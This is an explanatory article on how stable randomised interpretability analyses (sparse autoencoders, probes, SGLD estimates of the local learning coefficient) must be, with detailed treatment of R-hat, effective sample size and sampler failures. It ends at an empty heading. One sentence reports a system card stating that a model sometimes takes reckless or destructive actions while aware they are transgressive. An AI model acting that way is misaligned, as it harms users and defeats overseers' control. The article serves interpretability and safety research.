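# How stable must a randomised analysis of an AI model be before its results are interpreted?

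## Why the same analysis can give different answers

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. A trained network is a large set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For every input, it produces activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. Nobody can read millions of these numbers directly, so researchers run analyses on them. Several of the most common analyses depend on random choices, so running the same one twice can give different answers.

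*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is a feature. The two SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that fixed their random starting weights. Only 42% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other. Neither run had failed, and some of the unmatched features were interpretable. A researcher who had trained only one of the SAEs could not have been sure which features would reappear with a different seed.

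This matters for AI safety because developers now offer such outputs as evidence about their models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in 2025, was its first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic included emotion probes in an assessment of the model's welfare. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Other researchers use repeated measurements over the course of training to argue about how a model came to be the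 way it is. If another seed would have reversed the analysis behind any of these statements, the statement partly reflects the choice of seed.

### Three methods and where chance enters

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) explores the surroundings of a trained model. The inputs are the model's parameters, its training data and a handful of settings. The output is a list of nearby parameter settings, each with its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define each step by a rule equivalent to

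$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[\,n\beta\,\nabla L_{B_t}(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

where $w_t$ is the current parameter setting, $w^*$ the trained model, $n$ the number of training examples and $\epsilon$ the step size. The term with $\nabla L_{B_t}$, the slope of the average loss on a batch of examples, pushes the parameters towards lower loss, with a strength that $\beta$ controls. The term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards the trained model. Chance enters twice: through $B_t$, the random batch that stands in for the whole dataset, and through $\eta_t$, a random kick from a normal distribution with variance 1, which the factor $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ scales to the size of the step.

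A chain is one sequence of such steps, each starting where the last one ended. Researchers usually run several. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for instance, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025)

 reports eight independent chains of 4,000 steps each. The first 2,500 steps of every chain were burn-in, the early stretch that researchers throw away, which left 1,500 draws per chain and 12,000 in all.

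The analysis usually estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of a trained model's complexity based on how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Lau and colleagues illustrate it with two toy losses. Halving the allowed loss halves the qualifying area for $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which has a coefficient of 1, but removes only about 16% of the area for $w_1^2w_2^4$, which has a coefficient of 1/4. To estimate the LLC for a real network, they multiply the average rise in loss along the sampling chain by $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples the multiplier is about 1,086, so two chains whose average losses differ by 0.001 give estimates about one unit apart.

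Training an SAE starts from a large collection of activations, all from the same place in the model. An encoder turns each activation vector $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

Training shrinks the gap between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping few entries of $z$ active. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 directions in its main experiments, with 64 active at a time. A person or a language model then describes a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For example, one of Paulo and Belrose's features responds to percent symbols, and another to adverbs such as "often". The starting weights and the order of the data are random.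 This randomness has lasting effects because the loss has many local minima, where training can settle without reaching the lowest point overall, and the starting weights influence which minimum it settles in.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in sentiment. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and measure its accuracy on held-out ones. They split the examples into training and test sets at random, and the classifier's starting weights may also be random. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it, a limitation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) emphasise at length in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

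### Putting numbers on the spread

A run is one complete execution of an analysis. Its random choices come from a generator that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The seed values are arbitrary; *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent correctness, uses 42, 123 and 456. Even with a fixed seed, two runs can differ. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reran one configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor, and several scores changed by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

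When each run gives a single number, the standard deviation measures how much the runs differ. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of a probe on a small Qwen model under three seeds: 0.938, 0.938 and 0.896. The mean is 0.924, so two values are 0.014 above it and one is 0.028 below. Squaring these distances, adding them and dividing by two (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of about 0.0006. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.024. The paper reports 0.020, which is the result of dividing by three instead. With so few runs, the choice of divisor changes the standard deviation by about a fifth. Every accuracy in the table is also a multiple of 1/48, which would fit a test set of 48 items, and in that case the highest and lowest accuracies differ by only two answers.

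The standard error measures the uncertainty in the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.024/√3, or 0.014. With twelve runs and the same spread, it would fall to 0.007, while the standard deviation would stay near 0.024. The standard deviation indicates how far from the mean the next run might land. An unlabelled "±" in a results table can mean either the standard error or the standard deviation. The formula for the standard error assumes independent values, but successive steps of a chain are not independent, so 1,500 draws from one chain usually give less information than 1,500 independent draws would.

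SAE features are directions, so they can be compared by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), both of length one, it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, set the threshold for a match at 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is well above what chance would produce in a space of many dimensions, where random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, a common width for small language models, the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones would typically reach only about 0.15.

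### Four questions about one result

Discussions of reliability often conflate four questions: whether a result repeats under a new seed, whether it holds under other reasonable settings, whether it holds for a retrained model or new data, and whether it is true. A good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the others.

Repeating an analysis with a new seed keeps the model, data and settings fixed, and tests only the variation that the seed controls. Paulo and Belrose kept the order of the data constant, so their reruns test only the effect of starting weights. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the seeds determine, among other things, how the examples are split into training and test sets. Running three seeds can therefore be a stricter test of stability in one study than in another.

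Settings are choices a researcher makes deliberately, such as the step size of a sampler or the size of a dictionary, and often several values would be defensible. They can matter far more than the seed. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), LLC estimates for the same model varied by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's settings changed. Chains that share a setting also share any distortion it introduces, so close agreement among them does not reveal it. The paper recommends comparing LLC estimates only when the settings are the same.

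Changing the seed used to train a model produces a new model to study, so it tests something quite different from changing the seed of the analysis. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines attention heads (components that move information between words) that seem to help a model resolve ambiguous words. It found these heads mainly in two models, and treats it as an open question whether they arise at similar times and places in nine copies of Pythia-14M, trained on the same data from different seeds. A claim about language models in general needs to be tested across retrained copies like these, but a claim about one deployed model does not.

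New data can also change a result. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the standard deviation across seeds stayed below 0.01 when probes were tested on data from their own domain, but for two models it rose to about 0.20 when the probes were transferred between datasets. The terminology adds to the confusion, because *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses "variance" for changes that come from resampling the data and "robustness" for sensitivity to the choice of method, and neither term refers to a change of seed alone.

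A result can be stable without being true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to emotion because they had left out a standard statistical correction. The AI equivalent is a plausible finding from a network with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Such a finding may well repeat under every seed, because even random weights preserve some information about the input words, but it reveals nothing about what the model learned in training.

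The same work sorts the ways an interpretation can fail into four kinds. Reruns are good at exposing estimation error, which is the scatter across seeds, datasets and settings. They are much worse at exposing an explanation that fits the model badly, or a measured quantity that differs from the one in the claim. When several incompatible explanations fit equally well, reruns may reveal this by producing different ones, but a method biased towards one explanation will produce it every time. Probe accuracy is an example of a measured quantity that can differ from the claim. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), high accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a model represents a property linearly, even if it is stable across reruns. A result that fails to repeat may still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found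 that features which individually disappear from one SAE to the next can still span much the same region of activation space.

A stability threshold is the minimum level of agreement a result must reach before anyone interprets it. For example, *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) accepts an LLC estimate only if R-hat, a measure of agreement between chains, is at most 1.10. Such a rule directly tests whether the result repeats under new random choices. It covers other settings only when the reruns vary the settings too, and published definitions differ on whether they should. Barez and colleagues count seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs together as "stability", keep causal validity as a separate test, and concede that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. Even a strict threshold on reruns of one method on one model cannot establish that the finding would hold in a retrained copy, or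 that it is true of the original model, because every rerun uses the same parameters and assumptions.

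## Measuring agreement between chains

R-hat is the standard measure of agreement between chains. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced it in 1992 for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods in which each random sample depends on the one before. In the long run, the samples should follow a target distribution. In Bayesian statistics the target is usually the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the data. A chain that has run for too short a time may have covered only part of the target and still look settled. Comparing several chains can reveal this.

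### From two variances to R-hat

R-hat applies to one number at a time, such as a single parameter or the loss. Take $M$ chains and keep $N$ draws of that number from each after burn-in. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, define a within-chain variance $W$ and a between-chain variance $B$:

$$W=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m^2,\qquad B=\frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\bar\theta_m-\bar\theta)^2$$

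Here $s_m^2$ is the variance of the draws in chain $m$, $\bar\theta_m$ is their mean, and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of all the draws. The factor $N$ puts $B$ on the same scale as $W$. The mean of $N$ independent draws has a variance $N$ times smaller than a single draw, so if every draw were independent, $B$ and $W$ would both estimate the variance of the target. R-hat compares a weighted average of the two with $W$ alone:

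$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}}$$

Early in a run, no chain has yet covered the whole target, so $W$ tends to be too small. The weighted average tends to be too large if the chains started far apart. As the chains lengthen, both approach the true variance and their ratio falls towards 1.

Suppose four chains of 100 draws have means of 10, 11, 12 and 11, and $W$ is 4. The overall mean is 11, so the squared distances from it are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The variance of the chain means is the sum of these distances divided by three, or 0.667, and $B$ is 100 times that, or 66.7. The weighted average of $W$ and $B$ is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 66.7 = 4.627. Dividing this by $W$ and taking the square root gives an R-hat of about 1.08, which passes a limit of 1.1 but fails a limit of 1.01.

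### Effective sample size and Monte Carlo standard error

The Monte Carlo standard error is the uncertainty in an estimate that comes from using finitely many random draws. In the example, the estimate is the overall mean, 11. The chains are independent even though the draws within each chain are not, so we can calculate the standard error from the variance of the four chain means as √(0.667/4), or about 0.41. Treating all 400 draws as independent would give √(4/400) = 0.10, about a quarter of the correct size.

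The effective sample size (ESS) measures the same loss. It is the number of independent draws that would give the same standard error. Here it is 4/0.41², or about 24, so about 17 of these correlated draws carry as much information about the mean as one independent draw.

Four means are a thin basis for a standard error. If the chain means follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard error in the example runs from about 0.23 to 1.5. Software therefore also uses the correlations inside each chain. For one long chain,

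$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho_t}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.95 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step, the denominator is 39, and 400 draws are worth about ten. The version of ESS that Vehtari and colleagues recommend combines these correlations with the differences between chains. When chains are stuck in separate peaks of the target, it comes out close to the number of peaks found, whereas an ESS computed from one such chain can be far too high.

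Each estimated quantity has its own ESS. A run may estimate a mean well but the 5% and 95% quantiles badly, because many samplers explore the tails of a distribution less efficiently than its middle. Vehtari and colleagues therefore report a separate "tail" ESS, the smaller of the values for those two quantiles. They also note that judging whether a standard error is small enough requires knowledge of the subject. A standard error of 0.41 is small enough to distinguish a mean of 11 from one of 20, but much too large to distinguish it from one of 11.5.

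### From 1.1 to 1.01

The limit of 1.1 comes from a 2004 textbook by Gelman and colleagues, who called values below it acceptable for most examples but advised more precision for the final analysis of a critical problem. Researchers adopted the limit more widely than the advice. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, Vats and Knudson (2018) sampled 100 papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin, and found that 43 used 1.1, ten used a looser limit, and only 13 used 1.01 or less.

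Vats and Knudson argue that 1.1 is much too high, and their reason follows from the formulas above. The squared standard error of the overall mean is $B/(MN)$, so the ESS is $MNW/B$. Putting that into the definition of R-hat, and ignoring the small difference between $(N-1)/N$ and 1, gives

$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{M}{\mathrm{ESS}}}$$

With four chains, an R-hat of 1.1 corresponds to an ESS of 4/(1.1² − 1), or about 19, which is roughly five independent draws per chain. An R-hat of 1.01 corresponds to an ESS of about 199. The worked example is consistent with this formula, since an ESS of 24 gives an R-hat of √(1 + 4/24), or about 1.08.

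Vats and Knudson propose choosing the precision first and deriving the R-hat limit from it. If a 95% confidence interval for the mean is to be no wider than a tenth of the target distribution's standard deviation, the effective sample size must be at least 1,537. With three chains, that means an R-hat of at most 1.000976. Even a limit of 1.01 can be too lenient. In their example, three short chains gave an R-hat of 1.0053 while the estimated distribution was still far from the truth.

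Vehtari and colleagues chose an R-hat threshold of 1.01 because R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains have converged. Gelman and Rubin had expected the differences between chains to shrink steadily, in which case an R-hat of 1.1 would mean that running the chains longer would add little precision. In practice, the chains may first all move towards the centre of the target distribution and only later spread out again, which can cause an early dip. Vehtari and colleagues found that early dips below 1.01 were much rarer.

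They also simulated faults of known size. When one of four chains was off-centre, a limit of 1.01 detected shifts of a third of a standard deviation or more, while a limit of 1.1 detected only shifts of a full standard deviation. When all the chains drifted together, the 1.01 limit detected drifts that made up 2% of the total variance, compared with 30% for the 1.1 limit.

Detecting a shared drift requires splitting the chains. Four chains that all climb at the same rate have the same mean, so the basic R-hat is close to 1. Split R-hat cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which exposes the difference between early and late draws. Bob Carpenter, a developer of the statistical software Stan, describes a drawback in his blog post *The high cost of split R-hat* (2026). Splitting doubles the number of chains in the formula without adding any information, so a run needs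 about twice as many draws to get under the same limit. With four chains and an ESS of 400, R-hat is about 1.005 before splitting and 1.01 after.

| R-hat limit, four chains | ESS without splitting | ESS with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19 | 38 |
| 1.05 | 39 | 78 |
| 1.01 | 199 | 398 |

Carpenter doubts that the benefit of splitting always outweighs this drawback. Gelman remembered one case in which split R-hat had caught a problem that the ordinary version missed, but nobody could find it again, and Carpenter knows of no such case with Stan's default sampler. The simulated drifts show what splitting protects against in principle, but not how often a good modern sampler drifts in that way.

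Vehtari and colleagues changed the statistic as well as the limit, because the old R-hat could miss disagreement between chains in two situations. It compares means, so it stays near 1 when the chains have the same centre but different spreads. It also fails when extreme values make the variance infinite. In their tests, one of four chains either had a third of the variance of the others or was shifted by two units in a distribution with infinite variance. The old R-hat stayed below 1.1 every time.

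Rank normalisation limits the effect of extreme values on R-hat. It pools the draws from all the chains, ranks them, and replaces each draw with the value a normal distribution would have at that rank. With 400 draws, the largest becomes about 2.95, whether it was originally 15 or 15 million. A second R-hat, computed on "folded" draws, detects differences in spread. Folding replaces each draw with its distance from the overall median. The reported value is the larger of the two R-hats.

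The rank-normalised R-hat can still miss a disagreement. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023) combine chains drawn from uniform, normal and Laplace distributions that have the same centre and the same average distance from it. The chains disagree, but the rank-normalised R-hat is about 1. Moins and colleagues concede that such cases may never arise in practice. Their alternative compares the share of draws below $x$ across chains, for each value $x$, and reports the worst disagreement.

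Besides the R-hat limit of 1.01, Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and a rank-normalised ESS above 400, or 50 for each of the eight half-chains. Below that, they consider the estimated variances and correlations too noisy for R-hat or the ESS itself to be reliable. Carpenter finds 400 a little conservative for his own purposes, but agrees that an ESS below about 50 per chain is hard to estimate. Vats and Knudson regard R-hat and ESS for a mean as two forms of the same measurement. Vehtari and colleagues prefer to use them as separate checks, R-hat for whether the chains have mixed and ESS for whether there are enough draws.

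None of these numbers comes from a proof that chains below the limit have converged. Dan Simpson (2019), in *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die*, a blog post about the paper he wrote with Vehtari and Gelman, calls 1.01 a "fairly arbitrary threshold". He compares R-hat to the fuel light in a car, since a driver should stop for petrol when the light is on but still check the gauge when it is off. In the comments, Gelman says he tells students that an R-hat below 1.1 is fine, and that they must then test their computation on simulated data. According to *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of sampling methods from November, lowering the limit from 1.1 to 1.01 changes practical conclusions more often than one might expect.

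How strict a fixed limit is also depends on the size of the run. Moins and colleagues calculated that, for four chains that had converged, their version of R-hat would exceed 1.01 57% of the time at an ESS of 100, 26% at 200 and 4% at 400. To keep false alarms at 5% with an ESS of 400, the limit would have to be 1.005 for two chains, 1.01 for four and 1.144 for a hundred. "R-hat below 1.01" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of chains and the ESS.

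### What R-hat takes for granted

R-hat can miss disagreements that the chains have not had a chance to develop, so the most important condition for using it is that their starting points are spread more widely than the target distribution. Agreement between chains that started far apart shows that the starting point no longer matters, whereas chains that start together may agree only because none of them has moved far. LLC estimation does not normally meet this condition, because its chains usually all start at the trained model.

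Vats and Knudson sampled from a target with two peaks of equal weight, at 0 and 10, so its mean is 5. They started five chains at the peak at 0 and used steps too small to cross the gap easily. After 4,100 steps the chains met a limit of 1.001625, far stricter than 1.01, although none had reached the second peak.

Starting chains far apart does not help if they all fail in the same way. Vehtari and colleagues report such a failure in a standard test problem that estimates how much a treatment's effects vary across eight schools. Part of the target distribution is a narrow funnel that the sampler could not enter. They ran four chains of 400,000 steps, dropped the first half of each and kept every 200th draw from the rest. R-hat and ESS did not indicate a problem, yet the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the mean given by a better formulation of the same model. Histograms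 of each chain's ranks and warnings specific to the sampler did reveal the failure.

A theorem from October 2026 turns this kind of failure into a near certainty for one type of sampler. Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, studies samplers that draw every proposed move from one fixed distribution, regardless of where the chain currently is. The chain accepts a move from $x$ to $y$ with probability $\min(1, w(y)/w(x))$, where the weight $w$ is the density of the target divided by that of the proposal distribution. Every chain starts from a draw of the proposal distribution. The theorem describes a sequence of ever harder problems, for example in more and more dimensions, with a fixed number of chains (at least two) whose length grows. It has three further conditions:

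- The probability that any chain ever proposes a point in a certain region tends to zero.
- A second target has the same weights outside that region, up to a constant factor, and the sampler does converge to this second target in the number of steps allowed.
- The measured quantity is bounded, its variance under the second target does not vanish, and its means under the two targets differ by a gap that does not shrink.

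Under these conditions, the probability of a false approval tends to 1. R-hat falls below any fixed limit above 1, while every chain's average is wrong by almost the full gap or more.

In the proof, the sampler runs on both targets with the same random numbers. Until a proposal lands in the region, both runs make the same moves, so any statistic computed from the draws has the same value for both. If the region holds half of the target's probability but only one proposal in ten million lands there, four chains of 1,000 draws have about a 0.04% chance of finding it. A stricter limit does not help, and a more general inequality in the same paper extends the argument to any diagnostic that uses only the chains' output.

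The theorem does not cover samplers that build each step from the current position, such as SGLD, or independence samplers whose proposals regularly reach every important part of the target. Brown does not estimate how often real problems meet the theorem's conditions. The diagnostics can work well on easier problems. In *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference*, Rinkens, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested three samplers on models of heat passing through paraffin wax and of a fluid squeezed between two plates. These models have few enough parameters that the samples could be compared with a reference posterior. R-hat and ESS were a good qualitative guide to how far the samples were from that reference.

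### Predictions and weights in neural networks

Neural networks are a much harder case, because R-hat can show that chains agree on a network's predictions but not on its weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posteriors of two networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate method that took a great deal of computation and used the full training set at every step. One network classified small photographs and the other judged whether film reviews were positive. With three chains for each network, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the photographs and 98% of those on the reviews. R-hat was also low for most individual weights, but for some it was so large that the chains were clearly sampling different distributions of weights.

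Symmetry is part of the explanation. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves the network's output unchanged. Two chains can therefore settle on the same function with its units in a different order, which raises R-hat for individual weights without affecting any prediction. A low R-hat for a weight can also mislead. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the Stan forum, one participant points out that weights with no influence on the output look the same in every chain. Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the study, adds that randomly reordering the units during sampling would be legitimate and could easily make R-hat misleadingly low.

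Symmetry cannot explain all of the disagreement between chains, as Hoffman acknowledges, because symmetry alone would leave their predictions in full agreement. For about 9% of the predicted probabilities for the photographs, R-hat exceeded even the lenient limit of 1.1, which with three chains corresponds to an ESS of only about 14.

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same difference between outputs and weights in much smaller networks. Across four kinds of prior (the assumed distribution of the weights before training) and three dataset sizes, the highest R-hat for any network output was 1.021, and the maximum was below 1.01 in eleven of the twelve cases. Diagnostics for the weights were generally weaker, especially under the priors the paper proposes. Adjusting the sampler generally improved them without appreciably changing the predictions.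 The weak weight diagnostics may matter little for a claim about such a network's outputs, but a claim about a particular weight requires an R-hat for that weight.

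## Sampling estimates of the local learning coefficient

To estimate the LLC, researchers run chains that sample a network's weights, but keep only the average loss. The chains therefore have to agree on one number, which is easier than agreeing on every weight. However, the chains are often short, and the researcher chooses part of the target distribution.

### From a volume to an average loss

The LLC is an exponent. Let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of parameter settings near the trained model $w^*$ whose loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by less than $\delta$. For small $\delta$,

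$$V(\delta)\approx c\,\delta^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\delta\Big)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, the multiplicity. When $m$ is 1, as Lau and colleagues point out, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the parameters each time the allowed loss halves. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, its maximum. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance adds only 1/4, and a direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

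Measuring this volume directly is hopeless for a real network, so Lau and colleagues go through Bayesian statistics. They add up the posterior weight of all the settings near $w^*$. The negative logarithm of the total is approximately $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples. A result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe gives a second approximation to the same quantity, the average of $nL_n$ over a flattened posterior in which a factor $\beta=1/\log n$ weakens the influence of the loss. Equating the two and solving for $\lambda$ gives the estimator:

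$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The factor $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, a term from physics. The average runs over the distribution

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

in which the localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near the trained model.

Localisation also changes the answer. For a quadratic loss with curvature $\mu_i$ in direction $i$, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula equivalent to

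$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}$$

A direction contributes 0.45 instead of 0.5 when its $n\beta\mu_i$ is nine times $\gamma$, and 0.25 when the two are equal. The estimate is thus a soft count of the directions in which the data constrain the parameters more tightly than the localisation does.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate the theorem behind the estimator. Under certain technical conditions, the estimate is correct on average as $n$ grows, provided that $w^*$ is a local minimum and the sampling stays inside a bounded neighbourhood. They acknowledge that practice departs from the theorem because the pull towards $w^*$ has no hard boundary. Checkpoints from the middle of training, which are often the ones of interest, may also fail to be local minima.

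### Running the estimator

A typical estimate takes six steps:

1. Choose the step size, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the length of the chains, often after some trial runs.
2. Start a chain at the trained model $w^*$.
3. Take SGLD steps and record the loss at each one.
4. Discard the burn-in and average the remaining losses.
5. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.
6. Repeat from $w^*$ with new random numbers, then average over the chains.

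Lau and colleagues save computation in the third step by recording the loss on the current batch, which the gradient calculation already produces. The recorded loss is right on average but noisy. They also shuffle the data once and work through it in order, whereas the textbook method draws a new random batch each time.

Theory gives a specific temperature, but researchers often use a different one. Urdshals and colleagues, who studied how well the Pythia language models can be compressed, acknowledge that they could not use the theoretically justified temperature. Ji and colleagues scored their model on 5,475 positions in the text, for which theory gives an $n\beta$ of 636, but their largest set of SGLD runs used 1.77.

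The amount of sampling behind one estimate also varies a great deal:

| Study | Chains per estimate | Draws kept per chain |
|---|---|---|
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | 8 | 1,500 |
| Hitchcock and Hoogland | 1 | 5,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, SGLD runs | 2 | 60 |
| Ji and colleagues, Metropolis runs | 4 | usually 512 |

The accept-or-reject step of a Metropolis sampler removes the error caused by SGLD's finite step size. This step takes a lot of compute because it requires calculating the loss on the full evaluation set for every proposal.

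The studies' error bars also measure different things. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a single chain so they could test more networks, so their spread combines differences between networks with randomness in the sampler. Ji and colleagues report a Monte Carlo standard error for each Metropolis estimate, which covers only the sampler's randomness. The two are therefore not directly comparable as measures of uncertainty in the LLC.

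### How a chain goes wrong

If the step size is too large, the chain diverges. One step overshoots, the slope at the new point is steeper, and the next step overshoots further. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that Langevin steps of fixed size diverge when the slope grows faster than linearly with distance. They show that this happens in deep linear networks, which are simple models whose loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ for $N$ layers. The usual convergence guarantees for SGLD assume that the slope does not grow this fast, so they do not apply to deep linear networks with more than one layer.

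Chains that end in numerical overflow are easy to spot, but it is risky to discard them and average the rest. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on networks of about 10 million parameters, plain SGLD came closest to the right answer on average at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs also diverged.

A tiny step size causes the opposite failure. With a step size of $10^{-10}$, a thousand steps of pure noise move a typical parameter by about 0.0003. The loss hardly changes, so the estimate is close to zero in every chain. The spread between chains therefore can't distinguish a sampler that has barely moved from a network with a very low LLC.

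Between these extremes, a chain may move at a reasonable rate but stop too soon. Ji and colleagues checked 20,654 combinations of model component and training checkpoint. In 90.5% of them, the average loss was higher in the second half of the 60 retained draws than in the first, so the loss was still rising when the chains stopped. The reported averages also included the burn-in. Dropping it raised estimates above 0.1 by a median factor of 1.89 but barely changed the ranking of the components (median correlation 0.994).

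A chain can also leave the neighbourhood of $w^*$ and enter a region where the network behaves quite differently. Its average loss then no longer describes the neighbourhood of $w^*$, but the loss trace may still look flat once the chain is in the new region.

Negative estimates are the clearest sign of a problem, since the true LLC cannot be negative. They arise when the chain moves to points with lower loss than its starting point, for instance because $w^*$ lies on a slope. Discarding them or replacing them with zero hides the problem and does not correct the neighbouring positive estimates.

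Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, apply the estimator throughout training, although they note that the LLC is defined only at minima. They report stable estimates as long as $\gamma$ is large enough. They use plateaus in the resulting curve to divide the training of a small language model, with about 3 million parameters, into five stages, and they find similar divisions under other training seeds. This is good evidence that the curve repeats, but weaker evidence that it is the LLC, because strong localisation changes what the estimator measures. When $\gamma$ is much larger than every $n\beta\mu_i$, the quadratic formula reduces to $n\beta/(2\gamma)$ times the sum of the curvatures. The estimate then measures total curvature instead of giving a soft count of constrained directions, and doubling $\gamma$ halves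 it.

### Why agreement between chains means less here

R-hat relies on chains that start from spread-out points, but LLC chains all start from the same point. Their early agreement therefore comes from the shared start, and one would expect a low R-hat even if every chain were stuck. Splitting the chains reveals a shared drift only if the drift is visible within the length of the run.

The number of dimensions makes this worse. One attention head in Pythia-1B, the billion-parameter version of Pythia, has 2,097,920 parameters. If SGLD moved them by noise alone, the squared distance from the start would be a sum of about two million independent terms, and it would differ by only about 0.1% between chains, even if they moved in unrelated directions. If the loss depends slightly on each of very many directions, two chains will also have nearly the same loss long before either has explored much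 of the parameter space.

Some chains also share part of their randomness. In Ji and colleagues' SGLD runs, both chains saw the batches in the same order. An unlucky order shifts both estimates in the same direction, so the difference between them understates the uncertainty.

Each of their Metropolis chains starts at an independent draw from the Gaussian defined by the localisation term, rather than at a shared point. This Gaussian is at least as wide as the target distribution if the loss is quadratic. All 288 main estimates for the final checkpoint had an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 400.

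In a broader set of runs, Ji and colleagues varied the temperature and the radius (the standard deviation $1/\sqrt\gamma$ of the Gaussian), sampling each case once with the real loss and once with its quadratic approximation. Both versions passed the R-hat and sample size checks on the loss in 405 of 630 cases. Failures were concentrated where the loss most influenced the sampling, and in the largest components at the widest radius. At the two smaller radii, the chains passed at temperatures where the loss had hardly changed the distribution from the Gaussian they started from. The theoretical LLC belongs to the regime in which the loss dominates, and the chains did not converge well enough there for a verdict.

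### Networks with known answers

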